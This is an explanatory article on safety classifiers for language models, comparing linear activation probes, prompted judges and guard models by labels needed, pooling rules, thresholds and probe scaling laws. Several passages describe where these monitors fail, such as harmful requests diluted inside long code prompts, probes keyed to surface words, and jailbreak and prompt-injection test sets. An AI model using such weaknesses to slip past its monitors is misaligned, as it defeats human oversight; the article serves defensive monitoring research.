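# Linear probes, prompted judges and guard models as safety classifiers: how many labels each needs, and what holds under new attacks

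## Probes, prompted judges and guard models

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a text is harmful. The text may be a user's request to a language model, the model's reply, or the whole conversation. Companies that offer language models to the public run safety classifiers alongside them because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will still answer some of them if they are phrased cleverly. When a classifier flags a text, the company can block the reply, pass the conversation to a slower check, or keep a record.

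Most current safety classifiers belong to one of three types. A *linear probe* scores a text with a weighted sum of the numbers that a language model computes while processing that text. A *prompted judge* is a general language model given the text and a written instruction to classify it. A *guard model* is a separate language model that its developers have fine-tuned on examples that a person or another model has labelled harmful or harmless. Labelling takes time and money, and a new kind of harm may have only a few dozen labelled examples. So it matters which type performs best with few labels, and whether it still performs best when the texts change.

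### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for each token and outputs a new list, called the token's activation at that layer. Layers also draw on earlier tokens, so by the middle of the stack a token's activation contains a good deal of information about the text before it. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, so a 500-token message produces 40,000 activations, or more than 300 million numbers.

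A linear probe needs very little of this. In its plainest form it takes one activation h and computes

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation h, and b is a single number. w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sum w·h + b, known as the logit, can take any value, and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. For an invented activation of three numbers, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), with weights (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −1.0, the logit is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.5, and the score is 0.62.

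The weights come from logistic regression. Given labelled examples with activations hᵢ and labels yᵢ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the fitting procedure looks for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [yᵢ log sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²,

where sᵢ is the probe's score on example i. The sum grows when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term, the regularisation, grows with the size of the weights. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that fitting a linear classifier in this way is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

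Regularisation matters a lot when there are few labels. A probe with 8,192 weights and 200 training examples can nearly always classify those examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The penalty λ pushes the probe towards small weights and away from such accidental solutions. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) got their best results on raw activations with a penalty a thousand times stronger than their software's default.

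Whoever trains a probe also has to choose which layer it reads. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared many layers of Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, fitting on part of the training data and checking on the rest, and chose layer 31 of 80. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which covers the action records of AI agents, used a stricter version of this procedure. It rescaled every dimension of the activation, chose the layer and the penalty together on held-back parts of the training data, refit the probe on all the training data, and scored the test set once. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoided the choice by joining the activations of all layers into one very long vector, and found that probes on fewer layers did worse. But they had a large training set, and a probe on a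 vector that long is much more likely to overfit when it has only fifty labels.

### From token scores to one score for the text

A text has many tokens but needs one verdict, so the tokens' logits have to be combined. Researchers call this step pooling. The table shows five common pooling rules applied to two invented texts, one 40 tokens long and the other 10,000. Both contain the same harmful passage of 20 tokens somewhere in the middle. Every token in the passage has a logit of +6, and all other tokens have −2.

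| Pooling rule | How it works | Logit, 40 tokens | Logit, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Use the final token only | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Mean | Average over all tokens | +2.0 | −1.98 |
| Maximum | Use the highest token | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Moving average | Half the current token plus half the previous average; keep the highest value reached | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Attention weights | Weighted average with learned weights (here each harmful token weighs about 3,000 times as much as a harmless one) | +6.0 | +4.9 |

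The mean fails on the long text because 20 tokens at +6 cannot outweigh 9,980 at −2. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.69% of short requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 99.13% when such requests were placed inside very long prompts full of code.

Mean pooling is still popular because it makes training easy. A linear probe gives the same logit whether the activations are averaged before scoring or the token scores are averaged afterward, so each text can be reduced to one training vector. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this property in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* to train on averaged activations. At test time, they applied the same weights to each token and took the maximum of a moving average of the scores.

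The maximum has the opposite weakness, because one odd token can flag a text and longer texts contain more of them. If one token scores +6 among harmless tokens, the maximum is +6, the moving average peaks at +2, and the average over a sliding window of 16 tokens stays at −1.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore used such a window in training.

The probe scores a reply while the model is still writing it, but each training label describes the finished exchange. Suppose two conversations open identically and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet. To avoid this, the loss function weights each position t in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the window-averaged logit and τ sets how sharply the weights concentrate. Positions that the probe already scores as harmless add almost nothing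 to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation adds a lot.

Attention pooling learns two lists of weights, one for how harmful a token looks and one for how much it should count. McKenzie and colleagues give an example where the word "jammer" got a high harm score but "research" and "purposes" got most of the attention, so the probe classified the text as low-stakes. The learned weights can therefore play down a harmful token as well as emphasize one. Attention pooling also doesn't fully prevent dilution. Stretching the invented text to 900,000 tokens lowers the attention-weighted logit to −1.5.

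The last-token rule does very poorly in the table, but the table somewhat understates its performance, since a real final activation can carry information from the whole text. Published results conflict. McKenzie and colleagues found last-token probes consistently poor, while Tillman and Mossing found that the last token clearly beat an average of length-normalised activations. A good way to improve a last-token probe is to append a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and read the activation at the end of the question, when the model has been computing an answer. This takes some extra computation because the model must process the added words.

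### How the probe became a monitor

Probes began as a way to study neural networks. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that then represented words. Alain and Bengio proposed the same method for image models and gave it its name. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, and found that in the image classifier ResNet-50 the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. Belinkov's main caution was that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. This matters less for a monitor, which needs to predict harm rather than explain the model. A more serious problem for a monitor is that a probe may learn something that merely accompanies its target in the training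 data. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that these classifiers failed on changes as simple as negation, so they may have learned something other than truth. This criticism shaped the design of *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which prioritizes performance on unfamiliar data over performance on familiar data. Developers have meanwhile deployed probes. Anthropic uses a linear probe as the first stage of the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured on live traffic in December 2025, and Google has added probes to Gemini to detect cyberattack requests.

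### Prompted judges

A prompted judge needs no fitting. An operator writes an instruction, which can be one sentence or a policy of several pages, and sends it with the text to a general language model. Operators usually get a result from the model in one of three ways.

The simplest output from a prompted judge is a yes or no. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini models to classify each text and took the decision from the reply. This gives a verdict but no score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust if the judge flags too much.

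A finer method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. McKenzie and colleagues gave the judge two possible answers, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one low-stakes, and compared how likely the model found each. If the log-likelihoods are ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the score is

e^ℓ₁ / (e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂) = σ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

With ℓ₁ = −0.4 and ℓ₂ = −1.9, the score is 0.82. The method also produces a score when the judge would otherwise refuse to discuss the text, which happened often in the paper's data. It requires a service that reveals these probabilities.

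The operator can also ask the judge for a number, say from 0 to 100. McKenzie and colleagues made labels in a similar way, by having GPT-4o rate how high the stakes were from 1 to 10 and discarding everything rated 4 to 7 as ambiguous. Asking for a number works with any chat service. But with only 101 possible values, many texts will get the same score, and texts rated 80 won't necessarily be harmful 80% of the time.

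McKenzie and colleagues wrote four templates for the judge prompt and found that the choice mattered a lot, especially for small models. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their prompt and saw no significant improvement. A judge "without labels" may still have used some, since McKenzie and colleagues chose each model's template by its results on labelled data.

An operator can also put labelled examples in the judge's instruction, which is called few-shot prompting. Training uses examples to change w and b in a probe, or the model's own weights in a guard, and can then discard them. Few-shot prompting changes no weights, so the judge has to process the examples again with every text it classifies, and their effect disappears when the operator deletes them. Because the examples take up room in every prompt, ten fit easily but ten thousand would be impractical for most uses.

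### Guard models

Developers make a guard model by further training an existing language model on texts paired with the correct verdict. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the correct verdict more probable. Some developers keep the model's ordinary output and train it to write "safe" or "unsafe". Others, like McKenzie and colleagues in their comparison models, replace the output layer with a small classification layer and train the whole network. Both methods can change billions of weights, whereas a single-layer probe has a few thousand.

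The training sets vary enormously. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists 10,500 examples for Google's ShieldGemma, 86,759 for WildGuard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard.

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen3Guard, a widely tested guard model, by fine-tuning models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on more than 1.19 million examples. People labelled some of the data. The team labelled the rest by a vote among several Qwen models and checked the results against a small hand-labelled set. The guard classifies text as safe, controversial or unsafe. To find the controversial cases, the team trained one model on data with extra safe examples and another on data with extra unsafe ones, then marked the texts whose labels differed between the two. A streaming variant adds a small classifier that scores each token as it arrives, which makes it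 similar to a probe inside a guard model.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from another Alibaba group, describes a guard model whose first output token is its verdict. The probability of that token serves as the score, so an operator can stop there or let the model continue and explain its verdict. One large model wrote the training labels and a more capable one checked them.

Most guard models learn fixed rules in training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from what the examples marked unsafe have in common. Changing the policy therefore requires new labels and retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the written policy as an input at run time, along with the text, and reason about how it applies. They are guard models because OpenAI fine-tuned them for this work, though in use they behave much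 like a prompted judge. YuFeng-XGuard also accepts changes to its categories at run time.

A guard that works from a written policy must find the relevant clauses, sometimes in a long document, and apply them correctly. *LPG* (2026) identifies this as the hard part. Giving a policy to a guard that was never trained to use one achieves little. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents a guard built for user-defined policies, also tested Qwen3Guard with each policy as context, and Qwen3Guard still judged by its own fixed categories. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone, which suggests that labels carry information that is hard to write down as a rule.

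### What each needs access to

A probe needs the activations of the model it monitors. The company that runs the model already produces these when generating the reply, so running a probe takes very little extra computation. A customer who reaches the model only through a chat window or a programming interface normally gets only text and so cannot fit a probe. A probe's weights also work only for the model they were fitted to. If the company replaces that model, the activation coordinates no longer mean the same thing, and somebody has to fit a new w. Judges and guards need only the text, so they can monitor any model, including a competitor's, and can stay in place when it changes.

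### Recall, false alarms and thresholds

Any classifier that gives a score needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a text. Suppose a classifier scores a test set of 1,000 invented conversations, 100 harmful and 900 harmless.

| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 100) | Recall | Harmless flagged (of 900) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 60% | 9 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 85% | 45 | 5% |
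| 0.2 | 95 | 95% | 180 | 20% |

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise either rate but never reduces them. A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so it gives a single pair of recall and FPR values.

The AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds in one number. It is the fraction of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation (90,000 pairs here) in which the harmful one has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For these invented data the AUROC is about 0.95, if all scores between two neighbouring thresholds count as ties. Even with an AUROC of 0.95, this classifier misses 40 of the 100 harmful conversations at an FPR of 1%.

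Papers on guard models often report F1 instead, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. At the threshold of 0.5, precision is 85/130 and F1 is 0.74. With 9,000 harmless conversations rather than 900, and the same recall and FPR, F1 would drop to 0.27 but the AUROC would not change. This makes F1 scores hard to compare between test sets with different shares of harmful text.

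Choosing the threshold means deciding how many false alarms one caught attack is worth. Kramár and colleagues made this trade-off explicit by minimising a weighted error, with weights of 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues mostly set their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Setting a threshold this way requires few labels because ordinary traffic is plentiful, but measuring how much harm gets past it requires harmful examples, which are usually scarce.

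## What counts as a sample

Sample efficiency is the number of labels a method needs to reach a stated error on a stated test. Let E(n) be the method's average error on a test T after it has used n labels, where the average runs over many random draws of the n examples. Then

n(ε, T) = the smallest n for which E(n) ≤ ε.

The averaging matters because one lucky draw of 32 examples can make almost any method look good. The target ε and the test T matter even more. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured error as 1 − AUROC. Their probe on a 7-billion-parameter model needed about 330 labels to reach an error of 0.15 on plain requests, but about 61,000 when largely the same requests were placed inside jailbreak prompts, which are written to push a model into complying. A million labels did not bring that probe's error on the jailbreak task down to 0.10, so some targets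 may be unreachable with any number of labels.

The claim that probes need fewer labels than judges or guards is incomplete without a target, a test and a statement of which labels are counted. Published figures differ a great deal in which labels they include.

### The labels behind "few-shot"

Researchers often call a method few-shot or zero-shot by counting only the examples used to train it or included in its prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected that researchers were also using large labelled validation sets to choose prompts and training settings. They called this "tuned" few-shot learning and argued that it should be compared with methods that train on all the labels, including those in the validation set.

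They then removed the validation set and used only five examples to choose among up to 16 prompts. The chosen prompt scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best one on a test of factual recall. For most of the models, it beat a randomly picked prompt only about 56% of the time. The largest model was GPT-3, so the size of these gaps is out of date, but the examples used to choose a prompt should be counted for a safety judge too. McKenzie and colleagues used 1,908 labelled conversations to pick the templates for judges that they call zero-shot.

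Choosing a probe's settings takes labels too. For each training draw, Wu and Wei chose their simplest probe from at least 40 candidates, which combined five or more layers with eight penalty strengths. Tillman and Mossing compared layers, chose one about 75% of the way through the model, and used it in all their other experiments, including those with very few training examples. A team with 30 labels could use a layer from earlier work instead of using labels to choose one, though this is a bit risky. For judging whether statements are true, Wu and Wei found the best layer between 64% and 80% of the way through every model in one family, which is consistent with Tillman and Mossing's choice. But McKenzie and colleagues chose a layer only 39% of the way through their model.

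The same paper reports that as few as 32 examples from the deployment setting significantly improve a probe. That probe had already been trained on about 8,000 synthetic conversations, which were also used to choose its layer, so the 32 examples are only the new labels in a total of over 8,000.

A guard model has already been trained on labeled examples before a user gets it. *TRACE* lists 13,997 training examples for the first version of Meta's Llama Guard. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) draws on 208,000 queries from more than 55 public datasets, and *DT-Guard* (2026) starts from 1,918,565 raw samples. *StepGuard* (2026), a guard for AI agents, uses only 7,000 samples, half of them safe.

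Whether to count the labels used to train a guard model depends on the purpose of the comparison. An operator whose policy matches the guard's can use it without new labels, so a comparison that counts 50 labels for a probe and none for the guard is useful for choosing a product. Comparing how much each method learns per example requires counting all the labels. If the operator's policy differs from the guard's, many of the guard's training labels are wrong under the operator's policy.

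### Why labels are not interchangeable

Some examples are near-copies of others. Wu and Wei's prompt-injection test has 36,000 examples, but they come from 1,800 pairs of requests, each inserted into ten different texts. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on over a million labelled chunks. A chunk is a passage containing one request, action or explanation, so a single conversation can supply many. Thirty labels from one conversation usually carry less information than thirty from different users.

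Harmful examples are also much harder to find. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer picking at random has to read about 50,000 to find 50 harmful ones. It therefore matters whether a paper counts only harmful examples or all of them. Tillman and Mossing plot performance against the number of harmful examples and train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, so 32 on their axis means 64 labels. Wu and Wei count every labelled example.

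Developers can produce harmful examples on purpose instead of reading through text to find them. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, models trained to be safe rarely write unsafe replies, so the Qwen team generated them with base models, which have not yet had that training. The resulting examples may not closely resemble the replies the guard model will classify in use.

### Labels written by a language model

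In several of these projects, a language model also wrote the labels. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label both their training and test conversations, and they acknowledge that their probes may simply have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes".

A probe trained on a judge's labels learns to predict how that judge would label a text. If the same judge labels the test set, a high score shows that the probe imitates the judge well on new text, but it shows that the probe is accurate only to the extent that the judge is. Suppose the judge labels every harmful request written in a certain slang as safe. The probe learns to do the same, and the test counts each miss as a correct answer.

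Only labels from another source can expose such errors. McKenzie and colleagues had two people rate each of 20 conversations from every test dataset. The raters agreed with GPT-4o about 87% of the time and with each other about 78% of the time. On a set of hostile prompts where cultural background often mattered, the figures fell to 75% and 58%. These results support GPT-4o's labels reasonably well, but the sample was small, and the researchers had already removed the conversations that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous.

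If a probe agrees with a judge on 95% of texts and the judge agrees with people on 87%, the probe agrees with people on 82% to 92%. It reaches 92% only if the judge is wrong on every text where the probe and judge disagree.

Alfano and colleagues use a more careful model judge to label chunks. It works through a fixed graph of policy questions, follows both branches when an answer is uncertain, and labels a chunk only if every outcome it can reach agrees. Leaving the other chunks unlabelled should make the labels cleaner, but it also removes the doubtful cases from the score. Their probe caught 93.1% of harmful test chunks, while Kimi K3, a general language model prompted to monitor the text, caught 72.7%. Some of the gap may arise because the probe was trained on over a million examples of how the labelling judge applies the policy, and Kimi K3 was not.

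Model-written labels can still be useful. For Qwen3Guard, they reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. If precision and recall are both 0.9, one "unsafe" label in ten is wrong and one unsafe text in ten goes unmarked. Training on a large dataset often works despite such errors, but they make test results less reliable, so a team with few human labels should probably use them for testing.

### How many examples certify a threshold

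Suppose a classifier flags none of n harmless examples. How high could its false-positive rate still be? If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

| Harmless examples, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate |
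|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Certifying a false-alarm rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 harmless examples if the classifier flags none of them, and about 470 if it flags one. The expert-labelled harassment test in Tillman and Mossing has 373 harmless passages. A classifier that flagged none of them would have a certified rate of 0.8%, so the test is too small to certify 0.1%.

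Thirty-two labels may be enough to train a probe, but not to certify its threshold. If half are harmless, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 17% at best. Even that is too optimistic, because the probe was trained on those examples and will score them more accurately than new ones. The 3/n bound requires n harmless examples that weren't used in training. An operator can set the threshold at the highest score among them, and the bound still applies. Alfano and colleagues similarly used separate harmless recordings, setting the threshold to flag at most 5% of them.

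The rule also applies to missed attacks, but only harmful examples count. A classifier that catches 16 out of 16 harmful examples could still miss 17% of such attacks. Certifying 90% recall takes about 30 harmful examples with none missed, and certifying 99% takes about 300. For a new kind of harm, that may be several times the number needed to train the probe.

### Thousands of weights from dozens of examples

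The regularisation penalty is what lets 32 examples set 8,192 weights. At the minimum of the regularised loss the derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives

w = (1/2λ) Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ) hᵢ.

So w is a weighted sum of the training activations. With 32 examples it lies in a space of at most 32 dimensions, however long the activations are. Now let the penalty λ be very large. The weights shrink towards zero, and with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples every score sᵢ approaches ½. Each harmful activation then enters the sum with a factor of +½ and each harmless one with −½, so w points along

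μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ is the average activation of the harmful examples and μ₀ that of the harmless ones. A heavily regularised probe is close to a difference of class means. Features that vary at random from text to text, such as topic or tone, tend to cancel in the averages. A consistent difference between harmful and harmless texts remains.

A difference-of-means probe works better when the distance between the class means is large relative to the noise. In an invented case with 8,192 dimensions and equal, independent noise in each, 32 labels give an AUROC of about 0.98 if the true means are 10 standard deviations of the noise apart. If they are 4 apart, 32 labels give only 0.64, 320 give 0.85 and 3,200 give 0.99. Noise in real activations varies greatly by direction, so these figures are only illustrative. But the probe has the same number of weights throughout, which shows why that number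 is a poor guide to how many labels are needed.

The method also assumes that the concept lies along one direction. If fraud shifts the activations one way and threats shift them the opposite way, the average over both kinds of harm hardly differs from the harmless average, and the difference of means is mostly noise. Separate probes would solve this, but each would need its own labels.

There is some evidence that safety concepts are simple. Wu and Wei replaced a linear probe's weighted sum with a small neural network, which can combine features in more complicated ways. With a million labels for telling true statements from false ones, this lowered the AUROC by only 0.001 on average across 13 models. Tillman and Mossing used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a few active features out of about 512,000. They ranked the features by the difference between their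 class means. For harassment, a probe on the top ten was competitive when it had the most training data. Choosing those ten takes labels, however, so the result shows that the concept is compact but not that it can be found with few labels.

### Four premises and their objections

The usual case for probes is that a language model has already learned to tell harmful text from harmless text, so a few labels are enough to find where it stores the difference. For a small experiment in which a probe beats a judge to count as evidence that the probe will need fewer labels in practice, four things have to be true:

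1. A weighted sum of activations can read the concept.
2. The labelled examples single out the concept from other things that go along with it.
3. The texts in deployment resemble the labelled examples.
4. The rival judge had a good prompt.

Linear readability has the best support, but it varies by task. Wu and Wei also trained probes to detect whether a text broke a particular policy clause, using models of up to 72 billion parameters. No probe got its error down to 0.05, even with a million labels. Noisy labels may explain part of this. Even so, a team facing a new kind of harm can't assume that its concept will be easy for a probe to detect, and 30 labels are too few to check.

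The more serious objection is that a probe may learn only correlates of the label, such as vocabulary. A bag-of-words classifier uses only how often each word appears in a text. On the 14 public safety datasets where Wu and Wei could score such a classifier, it had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00, so a probe can do well on many of these datasets by learning vocabulary. With 32 labels, one of their probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 on half of them. On their own dataset of true and false statements, probes with so few labels were close to guessing. Probes probably need few labels on public data partly because a word list is easy to learn.

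The same thing can happen with synthetic data. McKenzie and colleagues filtered out samples with the most telling words, but a classifier using only word counts still labelled 88.9% of their training examples correctly. Their probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted "emergency".

When a probe relies on a word that merely correlates with harm, more labels of the same kind do not help, because the new examples contain the same correlation. Minimal pairs, in which two texts differ only in the words that decide the label, do help. Wu and Wei pair a request for a printer that makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home with one for "stage money" notes. Because "printer" appears in both texts, training on the pair gives the word no weight. Twenty such pairs might teach a probe more about harm than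 several hundred ordinary examples, although somebody has to write them.

Collecting more of the same examples doesn't settle whether deployment resembles them. McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic conversations averaged 99 tokens. Their test datasets, which stood in for real use, had average lengths from 23 to 804 tokens and quite different vocabulary. Attackers make the problem worse because they can change their wording after the probe is in place. The value of n(ε, T) for a test drawn from the training source may therefore be a poor guide to its value for next month's traffic.

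Finally, a probe can look efficient because the judge was weak. Tillman and Mossing say their figures for the prompted judge are probably pessimistic, since they put little effort into the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering. McKenzie and colleagues found probes less impressive against judges, which they attribute partly to having heavily optimised their prompts and partly to their training and test data differing more. Optimising a prompt also takes labels, so a fair experiment would use the same labelled examples to refine the judge's prompt and to set the probe's weights, layer and penalty.

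## How probe error falls as labels are added

A learning curve plots a method's error against the number of training labels, so it shows how many labels are needed to reach any target error. Wu and Wei measured learning curves for probes on 20 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on ten label counts, from 32 to one million, and fitted a formula to the results. A team could use such a formula to estimate, before labeling anything, how many labels it needs.

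### Six datasets of minimal pairs

Measuring a curve this long requires many labels and a task that a probe can't learn from only a few. Public safety datasets lacked one or the other, so Wu and Wei built six datasets of minimal pairs, each with up to a million training examples and a separate test set of 36,000.

| Task | What the two texts share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A sentence such as "Bruce Darnell served in …" | The answer: "United States Army" or "United States Marine Corps" |
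| Sycophancy | A user makes a claim and the assistant agrees | Whether the claim is true |
| Policy violation | A piece of content and a question about it | The policy clause shown with it |
| General harm | Most of the wording of a request | The words that make it harmful, typically about seven |
| Jailbreak | A jailbreak wrapper and a refusal | The request inside the wrapper |
| Prompt injection | An e-mail, web page or tool output, and a refusal | The request hidden inside it |

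The truth statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplace or record label, and the test uses relations that are not in the training data, so a probe can't succeed by learning which birthplaces are plausible. The jailbreak test is less strict because Wu and Wei split the data by request, not by wrapper, so the test prompts reuse the 261 wrappers from training.

For the general-harm pairs, Claude rewrote requests from 31 public sources and wrote a harmless counterpart to each. Writing half a million pairs this way introduced new word cues that hint at the label. For example, "never" appeared only in the harmful text in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless text, and editing reduced this surplus only to 7,377. An automatic check also flagged at least one label as possibly wrong in about 5% of pairs, which stayed in the data. The pairs are much cleaner than public data but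 still have some word cues and wrong labels.

Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe. The last-token probe reads one layer at the final token. The all-layer probe, which follows the design of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, reads every layer at every token. On a 7B model (about 7 billion parameters), the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

### The two laws

The error here is E = 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. The first law describes the error that remains when labels are plentiful. With N for the model's size in billions of parameters, it is

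E(N) = A · N^(−α).

For the all-layer probe on the truth task, the error floor for a model with N billion parameters is E(N) = A·N^(−α). Fitted to the seven models of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, A, the predicted error at one billion parameters, is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Each doubling of model size therefore multiplies the predicted error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B.

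The second law describes how the error gets from 0.5 down to the floor. Wu and Wei tried six standard functions for the share of this distance that a probe covers with D labels. The best one with a single parameter was

D / (D + D₀),

where D₀ is the number of labels that covers half the distance. They fitted D₀ to each model separately and got about 8,200 labels at 0.5B and 240 at 72B. Between these sizes, D₀ falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so they replaced the seven values with D₀ = B/√N, where B = 3,400. The share still to cover is then B / (B + D√N), which gives

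E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N).

The last fraction depends on the number of labels D and the model size N only through the product D√N. A model four times as large therefore needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance to its error floor, which is also lower.

Qwen2.5-7B has 7.62 billion parameters, so its error floor is 0.15 × 7.62^(−0.22) = 0.096 and √N is √7.62 = 2.76. With 1,000 labels, the remaining share of the gap between an error of 0.5 and the floor is 3,400 / (3,400 + 1,000 × 2.76) = 0.55. The predicted error is therefore 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.55 = 0.32.

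| Labels | Share of the distance still to cover | Predicted error | Predicted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 97% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 11% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With 32 labels this probe is barely better than guessing. Most of the improvement comes between a few hundred labels and 10,000.

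### How well the formula fits

The size law fits every Qwen2.5 model to within 0.012. The combined formula fits less closely, with a root-mean-square residual of 0.030 over 70 measurements and a largest residual of 0.115. Giving each model its own D₀ reduces the root-mean-square residual to 0.017.

A prediction that is off by 0.03 hardly matters when the error is 0.4, but it matters a lot near the floor, where the curve is so flat that a small change in error corresponds to a large change in labels. The formula predicts that the 7B model needs about 3,600 labels to reach an error of 0.20 and 8,000 to reach 0.15, but it actually needed 6,200 and 16,000. It didn't reach 0.10 with a million labels, although its predicted floor is 0.096. A team should probably treat the formula's label counts as correct only to within a factor of two or so.

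The half-way points for the truth task show where the formula goes wrong. The B/√N column is calculated from the single constant.

| Qwen2.5 model | All-layer probe, fitted D₀ | All-layer probe, B/√N | Last-token probe, fitted D₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,177 | 4,900 | 1,788 |
| 1.5B | 2,036 | 2,700 | 395 |
| 3B | 975 | 1,900 | 127 |
| 7B | 2,132 | 1,200 | 99 |
| 14B | 846 | 880 | 65 |
| 32B | 1,356 | 590 | 63 |
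| 72B | 243 | 400 | 15 |

Larger models generally need fewer labels, but with the all-layer probe, the 7B model needed more than twice as many as the 3B model to get half-way.

Wu and Wei also tested 13 models from four other families. The formula fits these slightly better and is typically off by 0.015 to 0.021, but the constants vary a lot. B ranges from about 400 for Qwen3.5 to 3,400 for Qwen2.5. A team therefore can't apply the constants above to its own model and has to fit new ones on a few smaller models of the same family. When Wu and Wei did this, they predicted the next model's error at the largest number of labels to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Over whole learning curves, the figure was 47%.

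The plain formula fits worst on general harm and prompt injection, with typical misses of 0.040 and 0.045. Adding an exponent g, so that the share still to cover becomes 1 / (1 + (D/D₀)^g), cuts these to 0.012 and 0.015. The fitted exponents are 0.42 and 0.37. An exponent below 1 means the error starts to fall early but approaches its floor very slowly. Going from half the distance to the floor to nine-tenths requires (D/D₀)^g = 9, so D = 9^(1/g) · D₀. This takes 9 times as many labels with g = 1, but about 180 times as many with g = 0.42. On these tasks, an encouraging result with 50 labels is therefore a poor guide to how many labels the probe will need to perform well.

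### Labels needed on each task

The measured curves are more useful than the formula for comparing tasks. The table shows how many labels the all-layer probe needed to reach errors of 0.20 and 0.10.

| Task | 7B, error 0.20 | 7B, error 0.10 | 72B, error 0.20 | 72B, error 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 96 | 920 | 32 or fewer | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 870 | 3,000 | 280 | 780 |
| Prompt injection | 250 | 8,200 | 34 | 1,300 |
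| Policy violation | 2,600 | 220,000 | 1,100 | 88,000 |
| Jailbreak | 5,000 | Not reached | 540 | 20,000 |
| Truth | 6,200 | Not reached | 480 | 2,900 |

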